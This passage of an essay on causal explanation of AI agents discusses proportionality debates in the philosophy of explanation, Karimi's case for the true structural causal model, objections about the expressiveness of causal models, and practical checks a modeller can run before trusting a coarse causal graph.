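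Learning programs also usually assume that there are no hidden common causes and that effects don't cancel out. The key-and-door agent nearly broke the second assumption, because the door's two effects on its reward almost cancelled. If they had cancelled exactly, a program could have produced a graph in which the door doesn't affect the reward. For software agents, a sensible compromise is to take the arrows that the code makes certain and learn only the rest.

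Finally, covering more possibilities takes more experiments. Suppose an analyst can switch off any of an agent's 20 components. Testing each one alone takes 20 experiments, but this would miss components that back each other up, like the vehicle's radar and camera. Testing every pair takes another 190 experiments, and every group of three another 1,140. Testing all combinations takes 1,048,576 in total. Sorting the components into five groups and switching each group off as a unit reduces that total to 32, but then the analyst can't tell which component in a group mattered.

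### Scarlet or red?

Philosophers have looked for a general rule for how detailed an explanation should be. In their standard example, from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo's criterion, called proportionality, is that a cause should include just enough detail to account for its effect.

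James Woodward adapted this criterion to interventionism, the view that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. In his 2010 version, an explanation should accurately convey when the effect would have been different, and nothing else. Every change in the cause should therefore change the effect. In the robot example, "the charge was 45%" corresponds to "scarlet", and "the margin was below 20" corresponds to "red".

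Woodward also values stability, which is greater when a causal relationship depends on fewer background conditions. The rule about the margin is more stable than the rule that the robot docks below 50% charge, because the margin rule holds anywhere in the corridor, while the 50% rule holds only when the robot's distance estimate is 30 metres.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that these criteria don't pick out the explanations scientists actually give. Her argument has three steps.

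1. Take a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at one and not the other, so every change in the cause changes the effect. This variable meets Woodward's condition as well as "red or not red" does.
2. Suppose we also require the variable to cover every way of producing the effect. "Red" now beats "scarlet", but it loses to "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or electrical stimulation of the brain". By the same standard, an ecologist who blames a shortage of rabbits on foxes should instead cite foxes or floods or hunters or influenza or earthquakes.
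3. Stability seems to count against such lists, because each item needs its own background conditions, such as light for seeing red. But someone can write those conditions into the variable: "a red target in good light, or food where the pigeon can smell it", and so on.

The final variable passes every test but means little more than "whatever makes the pigeon peck". Franklin-Hall compares it to Molière's joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. She argues that the problem arises because interventionism allows anything with at least two values to be a variable.

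Franklin-Hall considers allowing only "natural" properties, but she suspects that philosophers would copy their list of these from science. Another solution, from John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can control. We can change someone's behavior much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which favors psychological explanations. Her later proposal, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* (Franklin-Hall, 2019), is to cite the causes that do the most to make the event robust while adding the least detail.

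Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionism can already justify stopping at "red". Changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red, so the "red" explanation contains everything in the "scarlet or cyan" one and more. The long list implies only that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked if none of the listed causes had been present. It leaves out that changing the colour alone would have stopped the pecking, which somebody who wants to know what to change needs to know.

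Woodward's *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) revises his definition in response to such criticisms. Blanchard reports that the new version favours explanations that show the pattern of dependence more fully, and no longer requires each value of the cause to have a different effect. Elliott Sober and Lawrence Shapiro had objected to that requirement with a case in which X = 3 and X = 22 both make Y equal 6. "X was 3" hardly seems a worse explanation there than "X was 3 or 22". Woodward also introduces conditional irrelevance, under which an analyst can ignore finer detail if it makes no further difference once the coarse variable is fixed. An analyst can ignore the shade once the colour is fixed as red, but not the split between HDL and LDL once total cholesterol is fixed.

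Blanchard's reply is convincing for the pigeon, but it helps less with complex variables. It works because colour, food and tickling can occur together, so an experimenter can change one without changing the others. But shades of colour are mutually exclusive, and so are the states of an agent's memory. The reply doesn't prevent an analyst from grouping all the memory states that lead to a left turn and explaining the turn by "a left-turning memory". Proportionality even favours this explanation, although, like the sleep-inducing power, it only restates what it is meant to explain.

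An analyst can avoid such empty variables by dividing the memory into parts that vary independently, if the network allows it. She can also require the same variable to explain several behaviours. A group of memory states chosen only because they produce a left turn will probably be useless for predicting whether the agent later picks up a key.

### Does every explanation need the true causal model?

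Karimi argues that researchers on explainable AI disagree so much because they don't aim at a common target, and that the target should be the true structural causal model. He considers six questions:

- What explains the distribution of the data?
- What underlying factors generate the data?
- How does the AI model turn inputs into outputs?
- How do its internal mechanisms work?
- Why did it make this decision for this input?
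- Why would the decision have been different with another input?

He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches the true model's answer. He proves that the true model is sufficient to answer all six questions, assuming that it has no cycles or unmeasured common causes. This follows easily, because a full structural causal model determines every observational, interventional and counterfactual probability. He also proves that the true model is necessary, meaning that any model with a different equation, or a different distribution over outside influences, must get at least one question wrong.

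The necessity proof assumes that any two models differ in their answer to at least one question. The theorem follows directly, because any rival to the true model must then be wrong about at least one question. The result is therefore only as credible as this assumption. Karimi defends it for models that fit the same observations but differ in the direction of an arrow, which an intervention or a counterfactual would reveal.

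Other pairs of models can't be distinguished by any question about the agent's observable behaviour. For example, the coin-flipping agent that ignores the door follows the rule A = U, but a rival model could use A = 1 − U, so that the agent turns right when the hidden coin shows 0 instead of 1. Both models predict the same frequency of right turns, the same result for every experiment on the agent's surroundings, and the same action in any particular episode had those surroundings been different.

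Karimi could reply that his second question asks for the underlying factors, including how the coin works. In that case, the two models give different answers. But if a complete answer must include the equations, the theorem shows only that nobody can state the whole model correctly without knowing it.

Even if we accept the theorem, it applies only to someone who wants perfect answers to all six questions. The analyst who knew only the robot's charge had the wrong model but still correctly predicted what the robot would do at 90% charge. An exact model is also not always enough to explain a system, since a network's developers already have its exact equations and still struggle to explain it. Karimi accepts this and writes that even a perfect model of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts people understand. He also says that no single division into variables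 is correct for everyone, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem about "the unique true" model.

His main reply is that the theorems describe an ideal. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier anyone could build if they knew the true probabilities. Researchers rarely have that classifier, but they approximate it. He admits that this replaces one hard problem with another, but thinks it is better to work on the hard problem openly than to invent more methods that nobody can evaluate. He also accepts partial models, and says correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases.

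This is a reasonable defence, and it suits software agents better than most systems because an analyst can often check a counterfactual by rerunning the program. She can then measure how far an explanation is from the ideal for the questions she has tested.

Afroogh and colleagues, who include Karimi, are more cautious. They point out that causal claims need suitable experiments and assumptions about hidden common causes, the form of the model and the quality of the measurements. They write that these conditions are "often nontrivial to meet" in deep networks with very many variables. They credit causal methods with raising the standard for what counts as an explanation, but for most users they would rather have experts verify an AI system's outputs, much as doctors prescribed acetaminophen safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

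The objection about assumptions is stronger for some parts of an agent than for others. An analyst can set a unit inside a network directly, so she doesn't have to guess whether a hidden common cause explains its relation to the output. But she still has to guess what a group of units means, and an agent's physical surroundings can contain any number of hidden causes. Verification avoids these guesses, but good results in tested situations may not carry over to new ones. Bellot and colleagues proved this for agents whose observed behaviour fits more than one model of the world.

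### Objects, space and time

Another objection is that variables and arrows are poorly suited to describing much of what people want to explain. Jensen (2021) argues in *Improving Causal Inference by Increasing Model Expressiveness* that causal models lack objects, relations, time, space and hierarchy, all of which are common elsewhere in computer science. His example is the video game Angry Birds, in which players use a slingshot to fire birds at stacks of blocks. People quickly learn to predict which blocks will fall, but he thinks it would be difficult or impossible to model even one level accurately with standard causal methods.

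Part of the difficulty is that a standard model has a fixed list of variables. To record which block rests on which, it needs a yes-or-no variable for every ordered pair, which means 90 variables for 10 blocks and 380 for 20. A person needs only one rule, that a block falls if nothing supports it, and can apply this rule to a block she has never seen.

Karimi reports a related argument from Tobias Gerstenberg and Joshua Tenenbaum, who study how people reason with intuitive theories of the world. People think about physical events in terms of objects and forces, and ask questions like "what if this object hadn't been there?" Removing an object changes which variables exist, so setting one variable to a new value doesn't capture the question well. The question "what if a reasonable person had acted differently?" is also hard to write as an intervention.

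In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) add that people transfer causal knowledge between similar things, such as from cups to bowls, which is awkward to express in a structural causal model. They would put less emphasis on mathematical guarantees and more on models good enough to act on.

Karimi proposes adding layers of more abstract variables and combining causal models with symbolic reasoning. He concedes that this work is unfinished and that critics may be right to want different tools, such as probabilistic programs. He holds that questions about AI systems are causal and that structural causal models are one good way to answer them, but not the only one.

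The objection applies mainly to models with a fixed list of variables. Models written like programs can create new copies of a rule as needed, and Howard and Kunze's modules allow vehicles to be added and removed. Jensen himself wants more expressive causal models and doesn't suggest giving up interventions. But these models are harder to learn from data, and most published graphs of agents still use a short, fixed list of variables.

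### Checks before trusting a coarse graph

A modeller can run several checks without settling any of these disputes. The robot shows what each one can catch.

1. **Write down the questions first, with the exact change each one involves.** Making the robot "more cautious" could mean raising the margin at which it docks from 20 to 30, or budgeting 2% of charge per metre instead of 1%. With 85% charge and an estimate of 50 metres, the first change leaves the robot working and the second sends it back.
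2. **Set each coarse variable in several ways.** A margin of 15 can come from a charge of 45 and an estimate of 30, or from 95 and 80. If the robot docked in one case but not the other, Margin would be hiding a difference that matters.
3. **Change one part and see whether the other rules still hold.** Jensen calls this property modularity, and gives the example that physicists describe objects by mass because, unlike weight, it doesn't depend on gravity. If the robot moves to jobs 60 metres away, with no slip, it docks below 80% charge instead of 50%. The charge-only rule had a distance built into it.
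4. **Test suspicious pairs together.** If two components could back each other up, switch off both. Knowledge of the design can reduce the 190 pairs to a handful.
5. **Alter the model slightly.** Karimi recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis. If an analyst has estimated the docking limit as 20, give or take 2, a margin of 15 is safely below it. With a margin of 19, she can't be sure that the model explains the robot's return.
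6. **Compare the graph with a simpler rival on new cases.** The rival could be a rule that always predicts the most common action, or the same graph with one node removed. If it does equally well on the chosen questions, the extra structure hasn't earned its place.
7. **Count the tests behind any claim that something never happens.** If the graph makes no mistakes in n independent tests, the true error rate could still be about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is wrong less than once in a thousand cases therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake, all drawn from the conditions in which people will use it.
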